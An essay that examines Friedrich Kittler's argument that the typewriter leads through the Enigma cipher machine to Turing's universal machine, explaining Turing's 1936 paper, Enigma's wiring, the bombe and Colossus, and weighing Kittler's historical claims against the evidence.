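# Friedrich Kittler on the typewriter, Enigma and Turing's universal machine

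## Kittler's book and his account of the typewriter

*Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, by the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011), came out in German in 1986 and in English in 1999. It deals with three machines of the late nineteenth century. In the last chapter, Kittler argues that a line runs from the typewriter's separate keys to Enigma, the cipher machine that the German forces used in the Second World War, and from Enigma to the universal machine, a mathematical model of computing that the Englishman Alan Turing described in 1936. Digital computers are, in principle, versions of Turing's machine. Kittler therefore thinks that the history of writing runs from the pen through the office typewriter to the computer, where it ends.

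Kittler trained in literature. His family left East Germany for the West in 1958, and from 1963 he studied German, Romance languages and philosophy at Freiburg. His post-doctoral thesis, which became the book *Discourse Networks 1800/1900* (1985), divided the faculty. Heilmann and Schröter (2024), in *Friedrich A. Kittler*, count eleven referees' reports before it passed, while Alloa, in *Au pied de la lettre. L’infrastructuralisme de Kittler*, counts eighteen. Kittler later held chairs in Bochum and Berlin. Winthrop-Young (2011), in *Kittler and the Media*, divides his career into three stages, the first on literary texts, the second on media technologies and the last on ancient Greek systems of notation. *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* belongs to the second stage.

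Kittler took the most from Michel Foucault, the French historian of thought, who held that what people in a given period can say depends on rules they did not choose. Kittler added that these rules depend in turn on the period's equipment for storing and sending words. From the American engineer Claude Shannon he took a way of describing communication as signals, channels and noise, with meaning left out. He argued against the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan, for whom media extend the human body as a hammer extends the arm. Kittler thought instead that media shape people's senses and habits of thought. In his view, new media develop in response to earlier media, as weapons do to other weapons, and not in response to human needs, a process he called escalation. The two theorists disagreed less than Kittler made it sound. In Winthrop-Young and van den Oever's dialogue *Rethinking the Materiality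 of Technical Media*, Winthrop-Young, who co-translated the book, points out that McLuhan also saw how machines affect their users. But McLuhan still started from the body, which Kittler refused to do.

### One medium becomes three

The book's central claim is that writing had a monopoly on storing data until the end of the nineteenth century. Radical Philosophy's obituary *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011* puts this more carefully, saying that only writing could store events serially, in the order in which they happened. Paintings and statues also stored data, but not serially. People could record the course of a speech or a battle only by putting it into words, and whatever did not fit into words was lost. Kittler calls this the "bottleneck of the signifier", a signifier being the material side of a sign, such as the written word. Readers made up for the loss by imagining voices and scenes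 as they read, and Kittler believes that the literature of Goethe's time depended on this habit.

The phonograph records sound without putting it into words. Its needle traces the vibrations of the air, so it captures a speaker's coughs along with the sentences. Film does something similar with light. Kittler calls machines that store, transmit or process data in such ways technical media. Once they existed, separate machines handled sound, moving images and text.

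Kittler then pairs the three machines with three terms from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The gramophone goes with the real, which for Lacan is whatever signs cannot capture, because a recording picks up noise that no alphabet can spell. Film goes with the imaginary, in which people mistake themselves for something whole and continuous, because a projector makes separate stills look like smooth movement. The typewriter goes with the symbolic, the order of language, in which each sign is defined only by its difference from the others.

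This scheme is open to question. According to Winthrop-Young, Kittler himself thought the film section was the weakest part of the book. The typewriter also fits oddly with the other two media, because it records nothing that a pen could not. It did nothing to break writing's monopoly and was instead the form writing took after that monopoly ended. But the argument that leads to the computer needs only the third pairing, which can be stated without Lacan, in terms of what a keyboard does.

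### What a keyboard does to letters

A discrete symbol is a sign drawn from a finite set of clearly separate signs. Joined handwriting does not look discrete on paper, because the pen runs from one letter into the next, each e a writer makes has a slightly different shape, and there are any number of intermediate loops between a hasty e and a hasty l. A typewriter has a fixed set of signs. Each key prints the same letter at every press, and each letter stands in its own space. The gap between words is also one of these signs, since it has its own key, the space bar.

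Suppose a machine has forty signs, counting the blank, and sixty places to a line. Then there are exactly 40^60 possible lines, or roughly 10^96. That is an enormous number, but a finite one, and a list of sixty numbers between 1 and 40 picks out any one of the lines completely. No list of that kind captures a line of handwriting, since there is always something about the strokes that it leaves out. (Separate pieces are not enough, incidentally. A film also consists of separate frames, but a frame can show anything, so there is no finite stock to draw from.)

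Worn type or a heavy finger changes the print, but readers ignore this, just as they ignore the differences between handwritten e's. The alphabet is therefore discrete for a reader in both cases. Readers of handwriting have to sort the marks into letters after they are written, whereas a keyboard fixes each letter before any ink reaches the paper.

In *Discourse Networks*, Kittler argues that the typewriter separated hand, eye and letter. He relies on Angelo Beyerlen, an engineer who founded the first German typewriter business and whom Connor (1999) quotes at length in *Modernism and the Writing Hand*. Beyerlen observed that someone writing by hand must watch the line and guide the pen through every movement, whereas someone typing presses a key briefly and a complete letter appears away from the hands. Handwriting had also revealed the writer in a way that typing does not. In *Friedrich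 Kittler's Media Scenes*, a review of Kittler's essays, O'Gorman retells his example of a character in a book by Botho Strauss who is ashamed of his own scrawl because he sees his whole shrunken self in it.

Kittler's step from the hand to the author is harder to justify. He reasons that a writer who picks ready-made letters no longer forms anything, so the text's meaning comes from the differences between standard marks and no longer from an inner voice. Alloa quotes him as saying that standardised letters no longer transmit red blood or inner images. But most readers credit an author with the choice of words, and a writer who types still makes that choice. Kittler's conclusion follows only if handwriting did bind soul, hand and page together around 1800, and Connor thinks Kittler wildly overestimates that unity.

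Connor also objects, more simply, that typing does not remove the hand at all. It brings in the other hand and all the fingers, much as the piano does, and people of the late nineteenth century knew the piano well. This seems right about the body, but it does not refute the point about symbols, because striking a typewriter key harder produces the same letter, whereas striking a piano key harder produces a louder note.

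### Remington, the typist, Nietzsche and Heidegger

Kittler argues more through stories than through statistics, and his argument depends on some of the stories more than others. In one, Christopher Latham Sholes offers his typewriter to Thomas Edison, the inventor of the phonograph, who turns it down. The machine then goes to Remington, an arms maker. This appeals to Kittler because he holds that war drives media, but the story does not show that any army wanted a typewriter. O'Gorman remarks that the meeting with Edison is also the only justification for grouping the gramophone, film and the typewriter and no other media.

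The woman typist also matters to Kittler because the typewriter put women where text was produced. In his picture of 1800, men did the writing, while women inspired it and read the results. Paraphrasing the typewriter historian Bruce Bliven, he writes that real power over the flow of news and agendas passed to the front office. O'Gorman warns against reading this as liberation, since Kittler's typists pass on other people's words and function as parts of the apparatus. Kittler's picture of 1800 is also doubtful. Winthrop-Young objects that many more women wrote than Kittler admits, and that he mistook the later silence about them for their absence.

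The most famous case is Friedrich Nietzsche. In 1882, nearly blind, the philosopher acquired a Danish writing ball, an early typewriter made by Malling-Hansen. At the end of February he used it to tell his friend Heinrich Köselitz that our writing tools work with us on our thoughts. Kittler treats the remark almost as a founding sentence of media theory. According to Alloa, Kittler also sees the episode as Nietzsche's definitive shift from arguments to aphorisms and a telegraphic style.

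The letter is real, and its next sentence even supports Kittler. Nietzsche-Dokumentationszentrum Naumburg's *Die Feder kritzelt* gives both sentences, and in the second Nietzsche wonders when he will ever get his fingers to press out a long sentence. So the machine did shorten his prose while he used it. But the ball had been damaged in transport, he could not find the keys without looking, and he gave it up after six weeks and almost sixty typed pages, according to Klassik Stiftung Weimar's *Friedrich Nietzsche’s writing ball*. The dates count against the larger claim about style. The MIT Press Reader's *How Typing Transformed Nietzsche’s Consciousness* contrasts the typing Nietzsche with *The Birth of Tragedy* of 1872, and his style did change strikingly over that decade. But he had published *Human, All Too Human* in 1878 and *Daybreak* in 1881, both books of aphorisms, before he owned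 the machine. His failing eyes may explain both the short forms and the writing ball.

Kittler draws on Martin Heidegger's complaint about the typewriter and includes a text by him in the book. Heidegger's best-known attack on the machine comes from his 1942/43 lectures on Parmenides, where he told his students that the hand, together with the word, is the mark of being human, and that "the typewriter tears writing from the essential realm of the hand". Kittler accepts this description but does not share Heidegger's grief, and Connor calls the result "Heidegger without tears". Polt (2022), in *Heidegger’s Typewriter*, reports the discovery of a 1932 typewriter that Heidegger apparently signed, and uses it to ask whether typing really estranges anyone from language. Even if the signature is genuine, Heidegger could have owned the typewriter and still distrusted it.

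### Three phases

Kittler places the typewriter in a three-phase sequence on page 352 of the German edition, a passage that *Computers During World War Two*, by Goldstrasz and Pantle, quotes in translation. In the first phase, from the American Civil War on, film, the gramophone and the typewriter could store images, sound and text. The second began with the First World War and brought ways to transmit them, chiefly radio and then television. In the third, since the Second World War, the typewriter's "block diagram" passed into what Kittler calls the ultimate technology of calculability, the computer.

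The inventions fit Kittler's dates loosely. Goldstrasz and Pantle note that Reginald Fessenden made a first radio broadcast in 1906, eight years before the First World War. Kittler knows this, and argues that Fessenden's experiment could not go into mass production until the war came. His phases therefore mark when a technology spread, not when it was invented. Turing's 1936 model likewise came before the war that opens the third phase.

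A block diagram is an engineer's drawing that shows the parts of a system as boxes joined by lines, whatever the parts are made of. Kittler is therefore saying that the computer took over an arrangement from the typewriter, and he need not mean that it contains typewriter parts. Which arrangement was it, and did it begin with the typewriter?

### Why not begin with Gutenberg?

Printers had discrete symbols four centuries before Remington's typewriter. *Mediengeschichte als Medienarchäologie*, a German lecture text on the history of printing, identifies Johannes Gutenberg's casting method as his real invention. The printer cuts a letter in relief on a punch, uses the punch to make a hollow matrix, and casts almost any number of identical letters from the matrix. He also has blank pieces of metal that stand for nothing. Around 1450, printers therefore had a finite stock of identical signs,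 with a sign for the gap. Heidegger called the setting and pressing of type a preliminary form of the typewriter. Kittler, in a later essay that the lecture quotes, credits movable type with regularity, freedom from error and reproducibility. In his last decade, he more or less traced discrete symbols back further, to the Greek alphabet.

So discreteness alone cannot be what the typewriter added. The best reply on Kittler's behalf is that the typewriter changed when letters become discrete. Before it, authors normally wrote by hand, and a compositor later set the manuscript in type. A text composed at the keyboard is discrete from its first letter. This helps explain why Nietzsche is so useful to Kittler, even though he used a typewriter for only six weeks, and why he is more useful than the typist, who was often copying a manuscript or taking dictation.

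That reply is good but incomplete, because the compositor also picked letters one at a time from a finite stock. However, he then placed each letter himself, using judgement. Gutenberg's blanks came in several widths, so the printer could adjust a line until it pleased the eye. On an ordinary typewriter, one press of a key selects a sign, prints it and moves the paper along by one place, and the step is the same for an i, an m or a blank. The typist still chooses the key, but the mechanism does the rest in a short, repeated cycle that needs no judgement and could be written down as a rule. A printing press has no such cycle, because it puts a whole page on paper at once. If anything in the typewriter could be carried over to a quite different machine as a block diagram, it is this sequence of selecting, printing and moving on by one place.

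## How Kittler derives Turing's machine from the typewriter

Kittler believes that Turing's 1936 machine took its basic arrangement from the typewriter. The media historian Till Heilmann examined this idea in a book. His summary, quoted in Krentel's *Vom Schreiben für Computer zum Schreiben an Computern* (2014), is that the computer is in principle nothing but a head that reads and writes over a paper tape, and is therefore a typewriter. This inference is the argument's weak point, because a typewriter cannot read. How much that matters depends on how Turing's machine works.

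### Tape, states and rules

Turing, a 23-year-old Cambridge mathematician, was trying to solve a problem in logic, not design a computer. Logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether that system proves it. To show that no such method exists, Turing needed an exact definition of a mechanical method. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he approached this through numbers, calling a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal.

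A paper tape runs through the machine. It is divided into squares, each of which is either blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. Only one square is in the machine at a time, and Turing calls it the scanned square. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which work rather like places in a list of instructions. A table of rules determines, from the state and the scanned symbol alone, what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it goes into next.

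Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It starts in state 1 on a blank tape and has four rules:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

So the machine prints 0 in the first square, skips the second, prints 1 in the third and skips the fourth. It is then back in state 1, over the fifth square, and the cycle repeats. (Turing kept every other square free for rough notes, which this machine doesn't need.) With a point in front, the printed figures form the binary fraction 0.010101..., or one third, so four rules are enough to determine infinitely many digits.

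This machine only ever scans blank squares, so what it reads never changes what it does. Turing then gives a shorter table for the same sequence, with a single state, so the scanned symbol alone determines what the machine does. On a blank square, it prints 0. On a 0, it moves two squares to the right and prints 1. On a 1, it moves two squares to the right and prints 0. It keeps its place by reading the last figure it printed instead of by changing state, as the four-state machine does.

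### One machine that can imitate the others

A rule table is a finite piece of text. Turing writes any such table in a single row, using only seven different signs: A, C, D, L, R, N and the semicolon. State 1 becomes DA, state 2 becomes DAA, and so on. A blank becomes D, the figure 0 becomes DC and the figure 1 becomes DCC. L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move. The first rule in the table above (in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, go to state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA. Turing also gives each of the seven signs a digit, which turns the four-rule table into the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

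Once a table is a row of signs, it can go on a tape. Turing's universal machine starts with the coded table of some other machine, M, on its own tape. After the table it keeps a record of what is on M's tape, which square M is scanning and which state M is in. It takes M's current state and symbol from this record and compares them, sign by sign, with the beginnings of the coded rules until it finds the rule that fits. Then it copies the whole record further along the tape, making the changes that the rule requires. If M would print a 0 or a 1 at this step, the universal machine prints that figure too. By repeating this, it produces the same sequence as M, though very slowly. The same machine can do a different job if it starts with a different table on its tape.

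Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, suspects that Turing thought this obvious once he had the idea, since looking up rules and copying out results is clerical work, and Turing's machines simulate a clerk. The consequences were much less obvious. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, stresses that operations and numerical data could now take the same symbolic form, so a machine can read a program just as it reads numbers. Kittler calls the result the universal discrete machine.

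### The comparison, feature by feature

Kittler, in *There is No Software*, describes computing since Turing as a set of instructions operating on an "infinitely long paper band and its discrete signs". He reduces the machine's operations to writing and reading, going forward and going back. A blog post on another of his essays, *Media Wars* (2011), quotes him as saying that Turing's machine reduces the typewriter's "discrete but not yet binary systems to its very principle". A full comparison on these lines looks like this:

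| Feature | Typewriter | Turing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of signs | the characters on its keys | a finite alphabet |
| Where the signs go | places along a line | squares along a tape |
| Writing | a key prints one sign | a rule prints one sign |
| Moving on | the carriage steps one place | the tape shifts one square |
| Going back | the backspace key | a shift the other way |
| Removing a sign | overtyping or a rubber | a rule that leaves a blank |
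| What decides the next step | the typist | the state and the scanned sign |

The first five rows fit well. O'Gorman quotes Kittler's remark that the age of media "moves in jerks, like Turing's paper ribbon", and a typewriter carriage also moves in jerks. Most of Turing's rules print a sign and then move by one square, as a keystroke does. This similarity matters little, though. *Turing Machines* (De Mol 2018) describes a later version by the logician Emil Post in which each rule either prints or moves, never both, and that version can compute exactly the same things.

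The comparison with a typewriter fits erasing less well. A typewriter of the 1930s usually had a backspace key, but the typist still had to type over the mistake or rub it out, which tended to leave a mess. Turing's machine can make a square completely blank again, so it can routinely write temporary notes and remove them.

Kittler's phrase "not yet binary" is misleading if it implies that Turing's machine was binary. The machine's results consist of 0s and 1s, but the universal machine also writes letters and punctuation marks on its tape, which makes it closer to a typewriter than the phrase suggests. According to De Mol, Shannon proved in 1956 that two symbols are always enough.

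### What reading adds

The last row of the comparison matters more than the rest. De Mol writes a rule table as a function, which takes a state and a scanned symbol and gives a new symbol, a move and a new state. A typewriter fits a formula of nearly the same kind. It even has states, because with the shift lock on, the same key prints a capital. If Q stands for the states, Σ for the signs on the paper and K for the keys, then roughly:

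- Turing machine: Q × Σ → Σ × {left, right} × Q
- Typewriter: Q × K → Σ × {left, right} × Q

The formulas differ only in having Σ or K on the left. A Turing machine's next step depends on what is on the paper, while a typewriter's depends on which key a person presses, regardless of what is already on the page.

Turing considered machines that depend on a person, which he called choice machines. At certain points, such a machine cannot go on until an outside operator makes a choice. Turing limited his paper to automatic machines. In his terms, a typewriter is a choice machine that stops for its operator after every step.

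Suppose an engineer replaced the typist with clockwork that presses the keys but cannot read the page. The clockwork has a finite number of positions, say a hundred. Within a hundred strokes it must return to a position it has already been in, and from there it repeats itself. It could type 010101... forever, but it could never type 001011011101111..., where each run of 1s is one longer than the last, because that sequence never settles into a repeating pattern.

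Turing's second example prints this sequence with only five states, because the machine keeps the count on the tape rather than in its states. It goes back over the last run of 1s and puts a mark beside each. It then prints one new 1, and another for every mark, erasing the marks as it goes, so the new run is one longer than the old one.

De Mol gives a simple adding machine that relies on the same thing. It represents a number n by n + 1 copies of the figure 1, so to add 3 and 4 it starts with a block of four 1s, a 0, and a block of five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, moves right until it reads the 0, changes it to a 1, moves back to the left end and erases another 1. Eight 1s are left, which stand for 7. The same four states can add any two numbers because the machine finds the 0 between the blocks by reading.

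The typewriter is an odd precursor to Turing's machine. What is on the paper guides every step the machine takes, which is closer to Beyerlen's description of handwriting than to his description of typing.

Kittler includes reading in his own list of operations, and he could reply that Turing's machine combines the typewriter and the typist. That seems to me the most natural way to rescue the comparison, but then the typist supplies the most important part, and we still need to explain where Turing got the typist.

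### The clerk with squared paper

Turing himself derives the machine from a person doing sums. In the 1930s, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes, "a computer" still meant a person who did calculations, and Turing uses the word in that sense. His computer writes symbols on paper divided into squares, "like a child's arithmetic book". Schoolchildren sometimes use both dimensions of the page, but Turing thinks the second is never necessary, so he replaces the page with a tape divided into squares. The person can take in only so many squares at a glance and has only a finite number of relevant "states of mind". Turing splits the work into steps so simple that each changes at most one symbol. He then constructs a machine that has one state for each of the person's states of mind.

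Even the finite alphabet comes from this person. Turing argues that if there were infinitely many symbols, some of them would differ by arbitrarily little. In a footnote, he measures the difference between two symbols by how much printer's ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one shape into the other. So he did have printed marks in mind, but the limit on their number has nothing to do with keys. It comes from the need to tell symbols apart, which legible handwriting meets as well as type does. Elsewhere he imagines someone comparing two very long numbers figure by figure and ticking the figures off in pencil.

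The clerk therefore explains the signs, the squares and the single steps, as well as the reading and the rough notes, which the typewriter does not explain. Kittler's best reply is probably that Turing could picture a clerk as a machine because he lived among typists and office machines. De Mol does remark that the terms tape and read-write head reflect something of Turing's time. But people were doing arithmetic by rule on paper long before Remington sold typewriters.

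Kittler conflates the structural claim that Turing's machine resembles a typewriter with two historical claims, that the typewriter gave Turing his idea and that the computer descends from the typewriter. The structural claim is partly right, because both machines put signs from a finite set in a row, one at a time. But the resemblance lies more in Turing's illustration than in his mathematics, since De Mol points out that the tape and the head play no important role in the definition. The resemblance would hold even if Turing had never seen a typewriter, so the historical claims need evidence of their own.

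### Turing's boyhood typewriter

In the summer term of 1923, when he was ten or eleven, Turing wrote to his parents from school with an idea for a typewriter and a diagram of it. The letter survives in his papers, catalogued by King's College, Cambridge, as *AMT/K/1/3*. Hodges, in his 1983 biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, says that Turing had dreamt of inventing typewriters as a boy and that his mother owned one. He suggests that Turing "could well have begun by asking himself" what it means to call a typewriter mechanical.

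That is a reasonable guess, but Hodges offers it only as one, and Turing wrote the letter twelve years before his work on computable numbers. He also wrote home on 1 April 1923 with a fountain pen of his own invention, which he drew too, according to King's College Cambridge's *AMT/K/1/1*. Another letter, King's College Cambridge's *AMT/K/1/2*, is in his own "patent ink". The letters show that he liked to invent writing equipment as a boy, but not that he was thinking of a typewriter in 1935.

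In his later paper, Hodges says that Turing left no indication of how he developed his ideas that year. There is at least one rival story, from the mathematician Max Newman, whose Cambridge lectures introduced Turing to the problem. In a recollection that Anderson quotes, Newman says that he explained a constructive process as a purely mechanical one, and that he may even have said a machine could do it. Turing then took up the idea and followed it through. Newman was speaking some forty years later and may have remembered events as neater than they were, but his story at least concerns the right year and problem. Hodges also reports that someone else typed the text of Turing's paper and that Turing wrote in the equations by hand.

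### How computers acquired keyboards

Descent, unlike inspiration, concerns the machines that people built. In *Textverarbeitung*, a history of word processing first printed in 2012, Heilmann (2014) argues that computers are not writing tools by nature and had to become them. Krentel outlines the evidence, which Heilmann arranges in three phases.

The large computers of the 1940s served mainly military and business purposes. People wrote out instructions and put them on punched cards, which the machine processed in batches. Nobody sat down at such a computer to write. Turing helped to change this with the idea that the computer could translate a sufficiently formal language into its own code, an approach that eventually led to programming languages. In the early 1960s, programmers wanted to interact with the machine while it was running, so engineers connected computers to electric typewriters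 and teleprinters. Screens became standard only from the mid-1970s, with specialised computers for writing, and in the 1980s falling costs brought the personal computer into everyday life. The term "word processing" is closely linked to IBM's marketing of electronic typewriters.

Typewriters were used with computing machines before the 1960s. Colossus, an electronic machine that British codebreakers used from 1944, had one attached, and a wartime report on Codes and Ciphers describes the typewriter's "uncanny action" in printing the correct scores without human aid. But the typewriter only printed the results after Colossus had done the counting.

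The teleprinter, a kind of typewriter that sends and receives letters as electrical signals, is a better candidate for an ancestor. Hodges observes that Turing's machines needed only the kinds of operations that teleprinters and automatic telephone exchanges already performed. Many teleprinters could also read punched tape, which an office typewriter could not. Such a teleprinter would give Kittler a keyboard, discrete signs and some ability to read. But by Hodges's observation, the telephone exchange, which does not write at all, would be an equally good ancestor.

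Heilmann also explains why the typewriter seemed so convincing to Kittler, tracing the idea to the IBM PC/AT, a personal computer of the 1980s with a keyboard and a screen. This neatly turns Kittler's own theory of media against him, though Heilmann and Schröter still defend his model of escalation as relevant today. Kittler could still have been right, even if he got the idea from an IBM computer. The punched cards of the 1940s and the late arrival of keyboards are better evidence against him, but only against the claim of descent. His "block diagram" concerns how a machine works inside, which doesn't depend on when keyboards were first attached.

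## Enigma, Bletchley Park and the claim that war produced the computer

Kittler links the typewriter to the computer through Enigma, a cipher machine with a key for each of the 26 letters. The usual model did not print. Each key press lit one of 26 lamps, and a second operator wrote down the letter. Signallers sent the encrypted text by radio in Morse code. At the other end, an operator typed it into another Enigma with the same settings, and the lamps spelled out the message. Like the typewriter, Enigma began as office equipment. The German engineer Arthur Scherbius and his firm sold it to businesses from 1923, and the German forces adopted it a few years later.

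### A keyboard whose letters change

A key press sends current through a plugboard, where cables swap letters in pairs. The current then passes through three rotors, which are discs with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wiring connecting the two faces. A reflector sends the current back through the rotors by a different route. The current then passes through the plugboard again and lights a lamp.

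Suppose an operator uses the army's rotors I, II and III, in that order from the left, with the standard reflector B and everything set to A. One cable joins J with A, and another joins B with T. The operator presses J, which first turns the right-hand rotor by one place, and the current then takes this path:

| Part | Letter in | Letter out |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard | J | A |
| Right rotor | A | C |
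| Middle rotor | C | D |
| Left rotor | D | F |
| Reflector | F | S |
| Left rotor, going back | S | S |
| Middle rotor, going back | S | E |
| Right rotor, going back | E | B |
| Plugboard | B | T |

When the operator presses J, lamp T lights. Pressing J again moves the right-hand rotor on another place, and lamp D lights instead. The other rotors turn less often, rather like the digits of a mileage counter.

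The same route works in reverse, so at the first setting T would light J. This is why one machine could both encipher and decipher. The reflector sends the current back along a different wire from the one it arrived on, so no letter can light its own lamp.

Like a typewriter, Enigma cannot read what it has already produced. Its sequence of letter substitutions repeats after 16,900 key presses, when the rotors return to their starting position. The cycle is shorter than 26 × 26 × 26 because the middle rotor sometimes steps twice in a row.

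Enigma's security came from the number of possible settings. Three rotors with 26 positions each give 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. From December 1938, army operators chose three rotors from a set of five, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. They normally used ten plugboard cables, leaving six letters unplugged, which allows 26!/(6! × 10! × 2¹⁰), or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, arrangements. The product is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about five million years.

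### How the bombe ruled settings out

Polish codebreakers broke the German military Enigma before the British did. In 1932 the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of its rotors, using the theory of permutations and some key lists that a German spy had sold to the French. Durand-Richard and Guillot note in *The history of cracking the ENIGMA machine* that the Poles were reading German army messages in the 1930s, long before Turing worked on Enigma. According to *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, Rejewski designed a machine, the "bomba", to exploit the German practice of enciphering each message's three-letter key twice. When the Germans increased the choice of rotors from three to five, the number of rotor orders rose from 6 to 60, and the Poles would have needed ten times as many machines. In July 1939 they shared everything they had with the British and French.

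Turing joined Bletchley Park that September and looked for a method based on probable words, which the codebreakers called cribs. For example, a message from Admiral Dönitz near the end of the war contains the phrase FOLGENDES IST SOFORT ("the following is immediately ..."), which Enigma turned into RBBFPMHPHGCZXTDYGA. A codebreaker who guesses the phrase but not its place can slide it along the cipher text and reject every place where a letter falls on itself, because Enigma never turned a letter into itself. If the phrase began two letters later, the T of IST would fall on a T, so that place can be rejected. With 18 letters, this check rejects about half of all wrong places.

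In the right place, the crib contains a loop. At the 1st key press F became R, at the 17th R became G, and at the 4th G became F. (Dönitz's naval Enigma had a fourth rotor, but the reasoning is the same.)

The codebreaker now tests one setting of the rotors. That setting determines what the rotors and reflector do at each key press, but not which letter the plugboard swaps with F. Call this unknown partner x, which is F itself if F has no cable. At the 1st press, the plugboard turns F into x and the rotors turn x into some letter y. Since lamp R lit, the plugboard must swap y with R. At the 17th press, R therefore enters the rotors as y and comes out as some letter z, which must be G's partner. At the 4th press, G enters as z, and what comes out must be F's partner, x. If S₁, S₁₇ and S₄ stand for what the rotors and reflector do at those three presses, then:

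x = S₄(S₁₇(S₁(x)))

If a guess for x leads to a different letter, F would have two partners, which the plugboard does not allow. If all 26 possible guesses fail, the rotor setting is wrong however the plugboard is wired, so the codebreaker can ignore all 1.5 × 10¹⁴ plugboard pairings.

One loop is not enough, because about one guess in 26 survives by chance. Each further loop divides the number of surviving guesses by about 26. With three loops, only about 26 of the 17,576 rotor positions remain for each rotor order.

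The bombe carried out this test electrically. It contained many copies of Enigma's rotors, which its operators connected to match the loops in a crib. It ran through the rotor positions and stopped wherever it could not rule out a guess, and people then checked each stop. Another codebreaker, Gordon Welchman, added wiring that made further use of the fact that the plugboard paired letters, so if x is F's partner, F must also be x's partner. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, count 111 rotary switches and about 150 relays in Turing's bombe and class it as a special-purpose machine.

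### Two typewriters at war

Kittler's argument appears on page 367 of the German edition, in a passage that Heilmann and Schröter quote. He says that cryptography and codebreaking escalated together until it became urgent to automate decryption as well. A universal discrete machine, which could take the place of any other machine, was ideal for this. Elsewhere he says that the Second World War simply confronted two typewriters with each other, meaning the machines that enciphered German messages and the machines that deciphered them. His argument therefore has two premises and a conclusion:

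1. Because the Germans enciphered by machine, the British had to decipher by machine.
2. A universal machine was the right machine for deciphering.
3. So the war produced the computer.

He also believed this contest decided the war, because a machine that follows an algorithm loses to an enemy machine with a larger set of algorithms.

In a 1998 essay, *On the History of the Theory of Information Warfare*, Kittler extends the argument from the computer to its intelligence. He writes that the intelligence of Turing's and Shannon's computers came from "simulating enemy intelligence" rather than from modelling physical processes. The claim plays on the English word "intelligence", which also means secret information about an enemy. As evidence, he cites Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where Turing suggests that cryptography might be the most rewarding field for a thinking machine.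 Turing compares codebreaking with physics. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for a day or a message to the physical constants. But Turing says that discrete machinery can deal with cryptography very easily, and with physics less so.

This passage supports Kittler on one point, that ciphers suit a machine that handles only discrete symbols because they consist of such symbols, which Turing knew from experience. But Turing is discussing what these machines could do in future, not where they came from. He also treats the codebreaker as a kind of physicist who infers hidden rules from evidence, which is rather different from simulating an enemy. Guessing a crib does mean imagining what a German officer would write, but at Bletchley Park people did this, and the bombe simulated only Enigma.

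### What Bletchley Park built

Kittler is largely right that machine encryption called for machine decryption. People could break an Enigma by hand if it had no plugboard, but the plugboard usually defeated hand methods. Settings changed daily, and Stanford University's *Cryptography* stresses that the Allies could not wait for results at human speed.

But this does not mean the British needed a universal machine, and they did not build one to attack Enigma. Imitating another machine step by step is slow, whereas the bombe tested many consequences of a guess at once because its wiring matched the problem. With the parts available in 1940 and Enigma settings that changed every day, a specialised machine was the better choice. This is the biggest gap in Kittler's argument, because the wartime pressure that he thinks produced the universal machine favoured a specialised one.

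Colossus seems to help Kittler's case more, since it was electronic and much faster. But Copeland explains in *Colossus* that its target was not Enigma but a teleprinter cipher that Bletchley Park called Tunny. The Lorenz cipher machine produced Tunny, which the German High Command used to send messages to its army group commanders. In some ways Lorenz suits Kittler's story better than Enigma, because it worked directly with a teleprinter, whose code represents each character by five binary signs. The telephone engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus in 1943 with about 1,600 electronic valves. It read an intercepted message from a loop of punched tape, combined it with patterns from the German cipher wheels, and counted how often certain conditions held. An unusually high or low count suggested that the wheel settings were right.

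Copeland and Sommaruga call Colossus the first large-scale electronic digital computer, but Haigh and Priestley (2018) disagree in *Colossus and Programmability*. They had expected to confirm the usual view, but concluded that Colossus did no mathematics except counting and that its users could not fundamentally change its sequence of operations. They report that Flowers thought of it as a "processor", like the electronic telephone exchanges he worked on before and after the war. Jack Good, who had worked with Colossus, later claimed that it could almost have been made to multiply, which shows both how flexible it was and how far it was from a universal machine. The argument is partly about the word "computer", and Kittler's case gains little either way, because he needs a universal machine.

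Kittler also needs a link to Turing, and Colossus is less useful for this than the bombe. Durand-Richard and Guillot say in *Turing et cryptanalyse* that Turing did not contribute directly to building Colossus, although he developed the use of probability in codebreaking.

### The same idea without a war

Turing's universal machine came out of logic three years before the war. Goldstrasz and Pantle (1997), in *Simultaneous Independent Development of the Computer*, point to Emil Post, who independently described a similar system. In it, a worker moves along an endless line of boxes and can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box right or left, and check whether a box is marked. Although Post's description involves no typewriter or enemy, the worker can compute whatever a Turing machine can by following a fixed list of instructions.

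Kittler could accept all of this and still say that the war turned an idea on paper into a machine. Goldstrasz and Pantle answer with the example of the German engineer Konrad Zuse. As a student, Zuse hated long engineering calculations, and in 1936 he started building a calculating machine in his parents' Berlin living room. His family and friends helped to pay for it. He finished the mechanical Z1 in 1938, though it never worked properly. In 1941 he completed the Z3, which Copeland and Sommaruga consider the first working general-purpose digital computer controlled by a program. Goldstrasz and Pantle conclude that the war's role in the computer's development was coincidental, not necessary.

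They also turn one of Kittler's best-known phrases against him. In 1917 a German command stopped an engineer from broadcasting music to soldiers in the trenches, calling it a "misuse of military equipment", and Kittler applied the phrase to the whole entertainment industry. During the Second World War, Zuse built a special calculator, the S1, which helped an aircraft company adjust the wings of guided bombs. In *Konrad Zuse*, Goldstrasz and Pantle call this "military misuse of civilian equipment".

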